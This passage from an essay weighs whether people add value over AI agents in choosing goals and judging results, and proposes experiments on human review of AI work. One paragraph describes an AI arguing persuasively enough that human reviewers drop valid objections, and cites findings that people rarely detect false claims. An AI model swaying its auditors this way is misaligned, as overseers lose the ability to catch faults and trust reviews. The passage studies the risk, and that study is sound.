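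Kirgis and colleagues also didn't test people and agents working as a team. They fixed a software fault, gave the agents an extra day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research. A next experiment could have a researcher advise the agent for an hour a day. If a few hours of advice turned a rejected paper into a good one, that would be strong evidence that a person and a machine can each multiply what the other does.

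### Choosing goals and judging results

People who see AI as a tool can reply that all these tests concern the middle of a job. Somebody still has to decide which charity to raise money for, which events to forecast, and whether a paper is good enough to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such work to grow. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to outsourcing software development, where saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly large part of the effort.

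The reply describes current practice well, since people chose the task in every experiment discussed here. But an owner can choose a machine's task without understanding it, so choosing the task doesn't by itself show that the person's ability matters to the result. A stronger version of the reply is that people are better than machines at setting goals and judging results, or at least add something when they do so, and that can be tested.

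To test whether human judging adds anything, researchers could take several hundred pieces of AI work and hide known faults in some of them. They would have an AI reviewer check all of the work, then send some of it to human reviewers and release the rest. The human reviewers would be adding something if they caught faults that the AI reviewer had missed, without rejecting too much good work. They should be as busy as real reviewers, because someone with an afternoon to review one document may catch much more than someone with forty to review in a morning.

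The AI should also be free to argue for its work. In the persuasion experiments, people were very bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could influence their auditors. A reviewer who can spot a fault when given only the document might drop the objection after reading 300 confident words about why the fault doesn't matter.

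Choosing goals is harder to test because there is no answer key for what a person wants. But choosing a goal often means working out how to serve a larger one. If a hospital wants patients to recover sooner, whether it should study infections or staffing is partly a factual question, which an AI system could answer better or worse than a manager. Researchers could ask managers and AI systems to propose projects to speed recovery, carry out a random selection from each, and measure how soon patients recover.

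No such experiment could show that a machine was better at deciding whether the hospital should aim for recovery. If Sixtus V wanted the obelisk in front of St Peter's, a machine that picked another square would not have been more accurate than he was. People could keep this role even if machines became better at everything else, but the role takes authority rather than skill. Sixtus had just as much authority before anyone knew how to move the stone.
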